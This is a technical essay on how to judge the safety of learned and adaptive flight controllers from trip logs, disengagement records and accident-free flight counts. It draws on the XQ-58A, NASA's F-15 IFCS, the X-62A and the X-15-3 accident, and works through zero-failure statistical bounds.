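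Test point 5 also shows why pilot takeovers need a replay. A careful safety pilot will often act before an automatic trip would have, and the log alone is then not enough to tell whether the trip would have worked. In this example, the replay shows that the trips would not have worked, because they did not cover distance. If they had covered it, the pilot might simply have acted before them, and the event would not be evidence for or against them.

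### The hazard analysis of the XQ-58A

To classify events properly, reviewers need to know which dangers each safeguard cannot stop. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, by Bowers and Thomas, provides this kind of information for the XQ-58A. It presents a hazard analysis that the 40th Flight Test Squadron and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made before learned controllers first flew the aircraft in July 2023. Developers had trained the controllers by reinforcement learning to command roll rate, g and throttle.

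The method, System Theoretic Process Analysis, starts from the commands that people and computers can give. For each command, analysts ask what would happen if it never came, came when it should not, came at the wrong time, or lasted too long or too briefly. Then they ask why a person or computer might make that mistake. The method can find accidents in which every component works as designed. In the presentation's teaching example, software on the X-47B, an uncrewed carrier aircraft, wrongly infers a strong crosswind, so the aircraft abandons a landing when it has too little fuel to do so safely. The operator has a report that the wind is fine, expects the aircraft to land, and delays the override.

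The XQ-58A team treated the learned controller as a black box that could do anything at any time, and asked whether the protection around it could cope. It counted three groups of safeguards:

- **The aircraft's own mechanisms.** Automatic trips disabled the agent if it exceeded speed or altitude limits, and command limiters kept each of its commands between a minimum and a maximum.
- **Mechanisms in the autonomy software.** The developers had trained the agents in simulation to stay within the limits, and an agent that exceeded them would disable itself.
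- **Test procedures.** The remote pilot could disable the agent at any time and had to do so if it exceeded an abort limit. The team was also briefed on unsafe behaviour that the agent might show.

After the autonomy was automatically disabled, the aircraft levelled its wings and nose, held its speed and gave control to the remote pilot. A test conductor, an autonomy operator and a pilot in a chase aircraft also coordinated by voice.

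Reviewers can learn more about the controller from some of these safeguards than from others. Training an agent to stay within limits is part of making the controller, so if it works, reviewers should credit the controller. The agent's self-disable is a separate check, but it runs inside the same autonomy software. A fault in that software or its input data might affect both the agent and its self-disable, so reviewers should not count the self-disable as fully independent of the aircraft's trips without evidence that it is.

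The first of the three findings was that the command limiters checked each command separately, so they could not stop an unsafe combination of permitted commands. One example might be a hard pull during a fast roll, which loads the two wings unequally. The limiters also did not take earlier commands into account, so an agent could make the aircraft oscillate more and more widely. For example, if a hypothetical limiter allowed roll rates of up to 60 degrees per second in either direction, an agent could command 15 degrees per second to the right, then 30 to the left, then 45 to the right without exceeding the limit. Bowers and Thomas recommend a mechanism to prevent unsafe manoeuvres, whatever commands produce them.

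The team also could not easily change the speeds and altitudes that triggered the automatic disable. Testers would normally like to set a false floor, perhaps at 20,000 feet, and let the agent descend through it to see whether the disable works. On this aircraft they could test the mechanism only by approaching the real limits, where a failure would matter. The analysis recommends making the limits adjustable and involving testers earlier in the design. If the agent stayed within its limits for all three hours of the July flight, that flight gave no evidence that the automatic disable worked in the air.

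The last finding was that the remote pilot had no direct indication of the agent's status or actions. The display showed whether "autonomy mode" was on, but the mode could be on when the agent was not in control. The pilot might therefore intervene late, or blame the agent for something that another part of the system had done. If analysts used the hours of autonomy mode in the flight records to measure the agent's flying time, they would also count time when it wasn't flying. The recommended remedy is an unambiguous indication of the agent's status.

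Bowers and Thomas judge the three groups of safeguards "effective but imperfect". The aircraft's own mechanisms would not have prevented all the likely problems. The team could cover the gaps with test procedures, but these tended to be heavy-handed. The team identified these problems by analysis, and possibly none of them occurred in flight. Still, they suggest that the test procedures contributed more to the safe flight than an outsider might assume from a description of the aircraft's automatic protection.

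### Disengagements on NASA's F-15

NASA published much more about disengagements when it flew neural networks on a heavily modified F-15. Bosworth (2009), in *Integrated Resilient Aircraft Control Project*, dates the three phases of the work to 1999, 2006 and 2008, and the last flight to 30 January 2009. The first trials used a network already trained on the aircraft's aerodynamic data. FlightGlobal refers to 15 flights in total, in a campaign that covered altitudes from 16,000 to 34,000 feet.

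In 2006 NASA flew an aircraft with a neural network that learned during flight. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues explain in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that the network adjusted the controls to compensate for simulated damage, such as a jammed stabilator (a moving tail surface). A human pilot still chose every manoeuvre, and the network only added corrections. Its flight record therefore covers software with a more limited role than the agents on the X-62A.

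The network ran on a single computer with no duplicate. The engineers' main worry was a "hardover", a sudden and sustained command that pushes a control surface towards its extreme. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, reports simulations of hardovers. The original monitor disengaged the network whenever a quantity such as g or angle of attack passed a fixed limit. In a pitch-up hardover it disengaged the network at 6 g, as it should have, but the aircraft's momentum carried it on to about 10.5 g. In a roll hardover the engineers considered the aircraft's response unacceptable, but the monitor never disengaged the network because the sideways acceleration didn't reach the limit.

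The protection failed in both the pitch case and the roll case, but a log that recorded only disengagements would have shown the pitch case as a success and omitted the roll case.

The engineers added a "floating limiter", which monitors the network's commands rather than the aircraft's response. The command can change as fast as the controls allow within a window around its current value, but the window itself moves slowly. If the command reaches the edge, the limiter slows it to the window's speed, stops the network's learning and starts a timer. It disengages the network if the command stays at the edge for a tenth of a second in pitch or a quarter of a second in roll or yaw, or if the command passes an outer boundary. In the simulated hardovers, the floating limiter held the peak to about 2.3 g. Because the limiter can both slow commands and disengage the network, a reviewer needs to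 know which function acted.

Two sources report how the limiter performed in flight. Bomben and colleagues found no nuisance trips during normal flying, but "a few instances" in which aggressive flying led the limiter to disengage the network. In the *F-15 IFCS* slides, Bosworth, the chief engineer, attributes the only safety disengagements to very aggressive pilot inputs. Neither source gives an exact count or describes how close the aircraft came to harm, so an outsider cannot tell which trips were genuine and which were false. Bomben and colleagues mention nine flights by number, but the trips may have happened on others, so dividing "a few" by nine would give a meaningless rate.

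Still, a human provoked these disengagements, so they count against the network much less than disengagements in gentle flight would have.

The pilots also disengaged the network on purpose during 3 g turns, rolls and rolling reversals to find out how severely the aircraft would jolt. All these transitions were benign, which is evidence that control can pass safely back to the conventional system in those manoeuvres. Because these disengagements were deliberate, they don't show how often the network needed to be stopped. One mission ended early because a flight-control channel failed. If NASA had published a single total of "disengagements and early terminations", that total would have combined all these causes.

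Test rules also kept the F-15 away from some dangers. The pilots flew formation two aircraft widths apart, wider than normal, in case the network disengaged unexpectedly. The team did not simulate more severe tail failures because the return to normal control might have been too violent. Before each manoeuvre in the later phase, engineers simulated a hardover at every half-second of it, or 40 simulations for a 20-second manoeuvre. The team generally avoided flying in conditions where the predicted load exceeded 80% of the design limit.

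The network's most important fault showed up in pilots' ratings rather than as a disengagement. With a jammed stabilator, the network tended to worsen pilot-induced oscillations, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response fall out of step, so each correction adds to the problem. In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues report pilots' ratings for holding a precise position in formation, on a scale where a higher number is worse. The average was 4 with the network off and 5 with it on, and one pilot's rating went from 4 to 7. The ratings were few, but they led engineers to a design fault. One of the network's inputs rose and fell with the error the network was trying to correct, which encouraged it to keep increasing its response. A delay of about a twentieth of a second between the computers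 made the resulting oscillations worse. After a redesign, the average rating improved to 3.

The floating limiter permits quick, small movements in both directions, so it would not necessarily stop this sort of oscillation. The pilots dealt with it by flying carefully. In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes also found that the pilots learned to handle the jammed surface and unconsciously began moving the stick diagonally to compensate. The pilots acted as a safeguard without taking over from the network, so a count of trips and takeovers would not have included what they did. An uncrewed aircraft would have had no one on board to do the same.

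### What a missing trip count hides

Suppose two programmes each fly 21 times and report that every flight was safe. The protection never trips in the first programme, but it trips 15 times in the second, and the aircraft recovers each time.

The campaign without trips is mainly evidence about the controller. The controller flew 21 times without crossing a monitored limit, which suggests it would also stay within the limits on similar flights, provided that the monitor was working and a command limiter wasn't constantly reducing its commands. The campaign provides hardly any evidence about the fallback, because a fallback with a broken connection would have produced the same record.

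The campaign with 15 trips in 21 flights averaged 0.71 trips per flight, so its controller often approached the limits. This makes it better evidence about the fallback, though still not very strong. The fallback succeeded all 15 times, which puts the 95% upper bound on its chance of failure per trip at about 18%. A fallback that failed more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time. If it did fail on 18% of trips, and trips continued at the same rate, it would fail about once in every eight flights.

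Even this bound may be too low. If reviewers found that only three of the 15 trips were responses to real danger, the upper bound on the failure rate for recovery from real danger would rise to 63%. The other 12 would show only that the switch to the fallback works when the aircraft is already safe. The calculation also leaves out any threat that the monitor missed.

The average can also hide changes over time. If fourteen of the trips came in the first three flights, before engineers corrected a fault, the final controller would look quite good, but the trips might instead have been spread evenly across the campaign. On the X-62A, engineers changed the software almost daily during the ACE flights, so even a published total would combine the behaviour of many versions.

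These differences affect what the programme should do next. After the campaign without trips, the obvious step is to provoke some takeovers deliberately. After the other campaign, engineers should find out why the controller keeps reaching the limits before anyone considers removing the safety pilot. A reader who knows only that 21 flights were safe can't choose between these recommendations.

If a programme doesn't say whether it had any trips, its silence may be evidence that it did, because a programme with no trips has a good reason to announce the fact. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reader initially thinks a campaign is equally likely to have had trips or none. If 60% of trip-free programmes would announce their zero, and 10% of programmes with trips would publish a count, then silence raises the probability that there were trips from 50% to 69%. The shift is modest and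 depends on guesses about how press offices behave.

Gray, a safety pilot for ACE, told The Air Current that a safety trip can be "disconcerting", and he seemed to have experienced several. But he did not link the experience to a particular flight or agent, and the X-62A's trip system is decades older than its learned controllers, so he may have been describing trips that did not involve them.

### Why programmes might withhold trip data

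The programmes' announcements do not explain why they leave out trip counts, so any explanation is partly guesswork. Secrecy is the easiest reason to defend. A detailed trip log would reveal some of the same information as the ACE dogfight results, which officials kept secret. Unlike a bare total, it would show the speeds, heights and angles at which an agent fights, which limits it tends to approach and how the aircraft behaves just after a trip. An opponent could use this information to work out how to push the agent into a trip.

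Commercial interest probably matters as well. Four organisations supplied software for ACE's flights in December 2022, and publishing how often each one's software tripped a safeguard would in effect have ranked them publicly. Companies that hope to sell autonomy to air forces have little to gain from such a ranking. Their contracts may also treat test results as proprietary.

A fairer objection to publishing trip counts, that people would misread them, is a reason to publish the causes as well rather than withhold both. A team that pushes its controller towards the limits will record more trips than a team that flies gently, and its tests will be more informative. Strict limits also produce more trips than loose ones. If journalists or legislators treated every trip as a near-accident, they would penalise teams for good testing.

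Larson and colleagues published all the limits in their original monitor, including an angle of attack between −4 and 12 degrees, and the settings of the floating limiter. This openness was easier for NASA because its aircraft had extra control surfaces and, as Bosworth and Williams-Hayes point out, was not representative of production F-15s. The limits therefore revealed little about how an air force's F-15 would fight.

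### The contents of a useful trip log

Much of what a reviewer needs is easy to record. The F-15's research computer logged each change in the network's status, with the time and the reason. It also saved a set of the network's signals from engagement to disengagement. Separate flags showed whether the floating limiter had slowed a command, started its timer, reached an outer boundary or disengaged the network. The XQ-58A's control diagram includes the reason for an automatic disable among the signals the aircraft sends to its operators.

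A trip log that supports the classification procedure would contain the following fields.

| Field | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|
| Versions of the controller, monitor and fallback, with their settings | To avoid combining results from different systems |
| Time with the controller actually in command, and all test points flown, including uneventful ones | To calculate rates |
| Test rules in force, such as minimum height, spacing and simulated opponents | To identify dangers that the rules removed |
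| The controller's original command and the command that reached the aircraft | To find corrections by limiters and filters |
| Height, speed, attitude, g and distance from other aircraft, from several seconds before the event | To replay it and judge how dangerous it was |
| The limit that triggered the trip, its threshold, the measured value and the health of the sensor | To separate genuine trips from false ones |
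| Who or what disengaged the controller, and whether the action was planned | To separate automatic trips, pilot takeovers, deliberate tests and routine handovers |
| Times of detection, disengagement, the fallback's first command and full recovery | To find delays |
| Highest g, lowest height and closest approach after disengagement | To catch a trip that came too late |
| The pilot's control inputs during the recovery | To divide the credit between the fallback and the pilot |
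| The reviewers' verdict and the replay results behind it | To let others check the classification |

The log also needs entries for events without a trip, including threats that the monitor missed, long periods of correction by a limiter, and oscillations that the pilot managed without taking over. Engineers can search for these events after each flight by scanning the recorded data for near approaches to a limit and large differences between the original and final commands. Pilots' comments and ratings belong in the log too, because they exposed the fault in the F-15's network.

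A programme could publish a short summary and keep most of this secret. For each software version, the summary could give the hours under the controller's command, the number of test points, and counts of genuine trips, false trips, missed threats and unplanned pilot takeovers. It could name the type of limit involved, such as g or altitude, without giving the threshold. For the invented flight with seven test points, the summary would list one genuine trip, one false trip, and one missed threat that ended in a pilot takeover.

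## What a number of flights or hours can establish

The programmes publish no trip counts, so outsiders have little more to go on than a number of flights or hours and the absence of any reported accident. It is easy to calculate from such a record an upper limit on how dangerous the flights can have been, but for the flights made so far that limit is very loose.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose every flight has the same probability p of ending in a failure, and the outcome of one flight doesn't affect the others. One flight is clean with probability 1 − p, so n flights are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the luckier a programme must be to have a clean record. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which the chance of such luck has fallen to 5%:

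(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 20 flights, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Similarly, if failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of T hours without a failure is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λ is about 3/T.

The table applies both formulas to the programmes' actual flights and hours. The resulting limits are illustrative and assume that no accident went unreported.

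| Clean record | 95% upper limit on failures |
|---|---|
| HAVE HEAT, 8 flights | 31% per flight |
| X-62A in December 2022, 12 flights | 22% per flight |
| Air Combat Evolution, 21 flights | 13% per flight |
| XQ-58A in July 2023, 3 hours | 1 per hour |
| X-62A in December 2022, 17 hours | 0.18 per hour |
| Hypothetical, 300,000 hours | 10⁻⁵ per hour |
| Hypothetical, 3 billion hours | 10⁻⁹ per hour |

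The 13% figure is an upper limit at 95% confidence, not a prediction of how often the X-62A will crash. An arrangement that failed on 13% of its flights would still produce 21 clean flights in a row one time in 20. The same flights give an upper limit of 20% at 99% confidence and 3% at 50% confidence.

The calculation also needs a definition of failure. Failure here means an accident, so the limit applies to the whole runtime-assured system, not to the learned controller alone.

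### Comparison with ordinary accident rates

The US Air Force's most serious category of accident, the Class A mishap, covers accidents that kill or permanently disable someone, destroy an aircraft or cost more than a set sum. In the 2023 financial year, its crewed aircraft had about 1.18 Class A mishaps per 100,000 flying hours and its uncrewed aircraft 2.91, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force's costliest accidents, maintainer injuries rose in 2023* (2024). The crewed figure is only a rough yardstick for a modified F-16 because it includes transports and tankers as well as fighters.

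The upper limit on the accident rate from 17 accident-free hours is about 15,000 times the crewed rate. The limit is this high because 17 hours are far too few to distinguish a safe aircraft from an unsafe one, so it isn't evidence that the X-62A is dangerous. An aircraft with a thousand times the crewed fleet's accident rate would still have an 82% chance of completing 17 hours without an accident.

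Testers would need about 254,000 accident-free hours to bring the upper limit down to the crewed rate, or about 402,000 hours if one accident occurred. Reaching the rounder target of 10⁻⁵ per hour would take about 770 years at the pace of December 2022, when the X-62A flew 17 hours in 16 days. A hypothetical fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 250 hours a year, could reach that target in 12 years if the software stayed unchanged throughout.

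The civil target of 10⁻⁹ per hour is less strict than it may look. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that it amounts to about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an airliner has many critical systems. They add that military requirements are often lower, because complex technology that makes a system less safe in itself may protect it from the enemy. For a combat aircraft, 10⁻⁵ per hour is therefore a more natural comparison, and the published flights still fall short of it by a factor of thousands.

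### Why testing alone cannot reach very low rates

Adding more test aircraft doesn't make the stricter target practical to test. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. On average, testers would wait more than a million years for the first failure with a single copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. One failure is also too few to keep the risks of rejecting a good system and accepting a bad one acceptably low. In one of the paper's examples, testers need to see three failures, which would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

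The two NASA researchers then examined two possible shortcuts. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. They took data from an experiment in which a program failed on 98% of inputs at first and on less than 0.1% after five corrections. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 17 bugs to reach 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, and finding the last one would take about 22 billion test cases. The researchers calculated that running those cases would take 42 years, even assuming a very slow program that handled one input a minute in service and testing that ran 1,000 times faster.

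Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in data from a command and control system. The estimated average time to the next failure was 289 hours after the 40th failure and 1,054 hours after the 130th. It had grown less than fourfold, while total testing time had grown almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the remaining faults take longer to find because they rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

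The other shortcut is redundancy. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, and each version fails once in 10,000 hours. If the versions fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. But suppose a shared weakness makes two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, so testers assuming independence could underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs. Joint failures were much more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently.

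In runtime assurance, the chance that a learned controller makes a dangerous mistake can be multiplied by the chance that the protection fails only if the protection is no more likely to fail in the situations that cause the mistakes. A faulty altitude reading could easily cause both the mistake and the failure.

Littlewood and Strigini prefer to state the problem as a forecast. If an observer starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failure is t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). The chance of lasting as long again is therefore 50%. Applied to the X-62A's 17 hours as an illustration, the formula gives a 50% chance of another 17 hours without failure and less than a 2% chance of another 1,000. Those figures are far too pessimistic for an F-16 with a safety pilot, because a real observer knows a great deal about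 both before the first flight. A more optimistic forecast would rest mostly on that prior knowledge rather than on the 17 hours.

### Replies to the argument

Nobody has found a mistake in the arithmetic, so most replies propose ways to deal with it, such as testing faster. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, but answer that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment is sound and detects wrong results. The objection is stronger for a learned controller, because developers trained it in simulation, and a billion simulated hours cannot reveal a mistake that the simulator shares with the training. Simulated hours are very useful for finding faults, but they can't replace flight hours in the formula.

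Some practitioners think estimating failure probabilities for design faults wastes effort and invites self-delusion, and would rely on better engineering practice instead. Civil aviation has partly taken this course. The avionics software guidance quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* leaves out methods that predict reliability from development data, because their results did not deserve confidence. The industrial standard IEC 61508 does recommend probabilistic testing, with the caution that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

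Littlewood and Strigini criticize the first position. In 1993 they described it as requiring a very low failure probability, admitting that nobody can prove the software achieves it, and then certifying the software by some other, insufficient method. In 2011 they added that people who disagree about which practices make software safe are disagreeing about how often it will fail, so they need probabilities to settle the matter. This seems right, because even a weak estimate shows how weak the evidence is, which a list of good practices may not do.

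They also explained that they had not proposed a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, though people often cite them for one. What testers can show depends on the system, the evidence available and the money to collect it. A few lines of code in a nuclear protection system are a very different case from a national air traffic network.

The most practical response is to design the system so that nobody has to demonstrate the extreme figure. *Design for Validation* recommends that a system's reliability not depend directly on quantities that engineers cannot measure accurately. Littlewood and Strigini favour separate, simple safety mechanisms for the same reason, and cite British nuclear guidance under which assessors never assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Runtime assurance takes the same approach,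 which depends on how well the safety mechanism is separated from the rest of the system. Testers can then measure the protection per demand instead of per hour.

### Test points in the same flight

A programme can make its record look much stronger by counting test points instead of flights. Have Remy flew more than 100 test points in about six flights. If these were 100 independent trials, they would give an upper limit of 3% per test point.

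Test points in one flight usually share the weather, the crew, the software and the condition of the aircraft. If a sensor is slightly misaligned during that flight, the error affects all of them. Seventeen clean runs in a single flight are therefore weaker evidence than 17 on different days.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this problem. If n results come in groups of m, and results in the same group have correlation ρ, the effective number of independent results is n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ). With 100 test points in six flights, m is 16.7. If the correlation is 0.3, a value invented for illustration, the divisor is 1 + 15.7 × 0.3 = 5.7. The 100 test points then count as about 17 independent results, and the upper limit rises from 3% to 16%.

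| Assumed correlation | Effective number of test points | 95% upper limit per test point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 39 | 7% |
| 0.3 | 17 | 16% |
| 1 | 6 | 39% |

The formula is only approximate for a record without failures, because statisticians devised it to correct the uncertainty in an average. If each flight instead has its own failure probability, drawn from a beta distribution (a standard model for probabilities that vary), the same correlation of 0.3 gives an upper limit of about 9%. By either method, the simple calculation makes the record look at least three times as strong as it is.

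Engineers can't estimate the true correlation from a clean record, because there are no failures to compare. They could estimate something similar from continuous measurements, such as the highest g or closest approach in each run. If these vary much less within a flight than between flights, the test points within a flight are close to repeats.

Testers can reduce the problem by spreading their test points over more flights. With the same invented correlation, 100 test points flown two at a time over 50 flights would count as 77 independent points, for an upper limit of about 4%. This would cost much more, and packing many runs into one flight is sensible if the purpose is to find faults quickly.

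### Which version the flights tested

The formulas also assume that every trial tests the same thing. Kohler reports that more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software changed across Air Combat Evolution's 21 flights, an average of about 4,800 per flight. Shield AI staff say in The Aviationist's *AI Agents in Action* (2024) that the team changed more than 30,000 lines and adjusted up to 8 million neural-network parameters per agent in one four-week test window.

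The number of lines of code changed is a poor measure of how much the aircraft's behaviour changed. Retraining can change a network's behaviour without altering any code, and thousands of rewritten lines may have no effect on the flight path if they only record data.

A reviewer can pool all the flights, which gives the 13% limit, or restart the count at each change, which gives a limit for the latest version alone. The scond limit depends on how many times that version flew, which the programme has not published. For illustration, seven flights would give an upper limit of 35%, two would give 78%, and one would give 95%. Given the almost daily changes, the actual number may be closer to one or two than to seven.

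Even if the versions differed in safety, the pooled figure of 13% remains a valid upper limit on their average failure probability, weighted by the number of flights each made. This is because differences between versions make a clean run less likely than it would be if every version had the average failure probability. But a version put into operation could be much more likely to fail than the average. Suppose 20 flights used versions that never failed, and the last flight used one that failed half the time. The record would be clean half the time, and the pooled limit would give almost no information about the version the programme ended with.

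The argument for pooling results across versions is that engineers change software to improve it, so the latest version is probably at least as good as earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini are wary of this because a fix can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how bad that fault might be. They think the only way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time without seeing the fix cause a failure. They also cite evidence that some large systems eventually reach a point where the next fix is as likely to do harm as good.

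Ground tests can support pooling flights from different software versions. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* describes a Pentagon update that mentions new methods for testing whether agents comply with safety requirements, including collision avoidance and staying within the flight envelope. If every version passed the same demanding tests before it flew, a sudden, large drop in safety is less likely. The update gives no results from these tests, so an outsider can't judge how much the earlier flights should count.

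Another approach is to treat each version as one product of the same team and method. Littlewood and Strigini give (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) as the expected chance that a method succeeds again after n successes in n attempts, if the observer started with no opinion. Five good versions in a row would give the sixth a 6/7, or 86%, chance of being good. This is modest support, and it requires knowing that the first five were good, which a few clean flights of each would not establish.

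Whether to pool flights across versions of a learned controller should depend on the claim. If the claim is about a particular controller, the count should restart whenever someone retrains it. Pooling is much easier to defend for a claim about the X-62A's safety-trip system, because that system stayed the same. The count should then be of occasions when the system needed to trip, not of flights.

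Restarting the count is also open to abuse. If a team fixes a fault after every failure and reports only the flights since the latest fix, its reported record will never include a failure. Readers therefore need to know how many times the count has restarted and why.

### The X-15-3

The third X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft launched in midair from a B-52, had an unusual control system with a long record before a fatal accident. The system was adaptive rather than learned, meaning that it adjusted itself in flight by a rule engineers had written and was not trained on data. The accident also had several other causes. The case is still a useful check on the arithmetic, because a reviewer could have calculated a bound from that record the day before the accident.

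The system continually adjusted its gain, which is how strongly it moved the control surfaces in response to an error. It raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, then adjusted it to keep the oscillation small. As a result, the aircraft responded steadily from the thick lower air to the edge of space. Its pilots preferred this system to the fixed-gain one on the other two X-15s for flights out of the atmosphere.

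NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports 65 flights with the system, including the last, on which the aircraft was lost. An average flight lasted about 12 minutes after release. By 14 November 1967, the system had therefore flown 64 times, for a total of about 13 hours, without the loss of the aircraft. The bound gives an upper limit on the loss rate of 4.6% per flight, or 0.23 per hour.

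The next day Major Michael Adams took the aircraft up to about 260,000 feet. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives a timeline. One minute after release, the motor of an experiment in a wingtip pod began arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, by Thompson and Welsh, explains that the disturbance repeatedly drove the gain too low and slowed its recovery. The aircraft drifted off its heading and, less than four minutes after release, entered a spin. It came out of the spin half a minute later in an inverted dive. Seven seconds after that, the adaptive system began swinging the control surfaces from one extreme to the other as fast as they could move. The aircraft broke up and Adams died.

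Engineers understood what caused the final oscillation. Very large signals could hide the small oscillation that the system used to set its gain. The gain then rose too far, and the controls oscillated until they reached their maximum speed and could not settle. Because the same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, too much demand for one could also leave no control over the other.

Barshi and colleagues attribute the destruction to the loads from this oscillation, but trace the accident's causes much further back. Managers had not required environmental testing of the experiment before it flew. Ground controllers had clear signs of malfunction but didn't abort the flight. If they had, Adams would very likely have survived. His main attitude display had two modes that were easy to confuse, and he apparently forgot to disengage the adaptive system when he changed to manual control. *A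 Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

The loss of the aircraft on its 65th flight with the system did not contradict the upper bound of 4.6%, which allows about one loss in every 22 flights. If the true risk had been one in 65, the chance of completing the first 64 flights without a loss would have been about 37%. The 64 successes were therefore far from proof that the system was safe.

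NASA's reliability figures were also reassuring, but they covered component failures. In 65 flights, only two persistent failures affected the system's performance, and engineers had predicted a mean time between failures of 200 hours. The oscillation could occur with every component working, so a low failure count was little evidence that it would not occur.

The record also looks worse if failure means loss of control instead of loss of the aircraft. NASA reports that this kind of oscillation made the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll on two flights. At least one came before the final flight, and the other may have been the final flight. With one such failure in 64 flights, the upper limit on the probability of losing control is about 7% per flight, and with two it is about 9.5%. The incidents matter more than these higher limits because they had already exposed the fault that later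 broke up the aircraft.

The aircraft was not quite the same on all 64 flights, because the experiment that caused the electrical disturbance was running on a high-altitude flight for the first time. A reviewer comparing equipment lists on 14 November could have noticed the change and asked whether anyone had tested the experiment under those conditions.

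## Testing a fallback that is rarely needed

A fallback does nothing for most of a flight, so reviewers should measure its record in demands (the times it was needed) instead of flight hours. They need to know how many demands there were and how many ended in failure.

### How many demands are enough

The formula for clean flights also works for independent demands on the fallback, where p is the probability of failure on demand. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1%, testers need 299 demands without a failure, because 299 is the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is no more than 0.05.

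| Target for the probability of failure on demand | Demands needed if none fails | Demands needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

Testing time depends on whether testers provoke demands on the fallback or wait for them. For example, a team that provokes six demands per flight would need 50 flights to reach 299 demands. If the team waits for the controller to get into trouble by itself, and this happens once in ten flights, it would need 2,990 flights. The X-62A made 12 flights in 16 days in December 2022. At that rate, 50 flights would take about ten weeks and 2,990 would take about 11 years.

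Six demands in one flight are not fully independent, for the same reasons that test points in one flight are not. With a correlation of 0.1 between them, assumed for illustration, the number of flights needed rises from 50 to 75, which is still manageable.

The Test Pilot School may already have much of this evidence for the X-62A, whose safety-trip system The Air Current traces to the late 1990s. Genuine trips from two decades of conventional experiments could count towards the 299 if the logs distinguish them from false trips. They would be evidence about the trip system and the safety pilot together, because the pilot completes the recovery.

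Testers can also examine the monitor and the fallback separately. A pilot can test the fallback alone by pressing the disengage button in a steep turn. Have Raider, an earlier project on the same aircraft with a conventional autonomous controller, ran a monitor without its fallback. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* explains that the project's automatic system for avoiding midair collisions only recorded when it would have acted, while the safety pilot provided the protection. Such a recording can reveal missed threats and false trips, but it doesn't test the fallback, which never has to fly the aircraft.

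A team can combine the two kinds of test. If the monitor misses a threat with probability m and the fallback fails with probability f, both work with probability (1 − m)(1 − f). Recording 299 correctly detected threats and 299 successful takeovers therefore provides the same evidence as 299 successful complete demands. This assumes that the fallback is no more likely to fail in the situations the monitor detects than in the ones the testers chose.

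### What zero trips means

If a programme reports that its protection never tripped in 21 flights, the aircraft may never have come close to a limit, or the monitor may have been unable to detect a violation because of a broken connection or a wrongly set threshold. Which explanation is more likely depends on whether anyone would have noticed a violation that the monitor missed.

In this illustration, a reviewer initially assigns a 5% probability to the monitor being blind and expects 0.1 demands per flight, or 2.1 over the campaign. The reviewer also assumes that a working monitor catches every threat and never trips falsely.

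If an independent recorder would have revealed any violation, and engineers checked its data after every flight, a record with no trips and no violations means that there were no demands on the monitor. That is equally likely whether the monitor is blind or working, so the probability that it is blind stays at 5%.

If nobody would have noticed a violation, zero trips counts against the monitor. A working monitor would have had no reason to trip with probability e^(−2.1), or 12%, while a blind one is certain not to trip. By Bayes' rule, the suspicion becomes

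0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.12) ≈ 30%

The table shows how the result changes with the expected number of demands and the share of violations that would have come to light.

| Expected demands per flight | All violations seen | Half seen | None seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 13% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 5% | 55% | 97% |

If some violations could go unnoticed, zero trips is more worrying with a clumsy controller than with a careful one. Hitting the ground is impossible to miss, but other violations are easy to overlook, especially if the recorder uses the same faulty sensor as the monitor.

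A few false trips would be some evidence that the monitor works. If a working monitor would also produce 0.1 false trips per flight, seeing none raises the probability that the monitor is not working to 30%, even if every violation would be seen.

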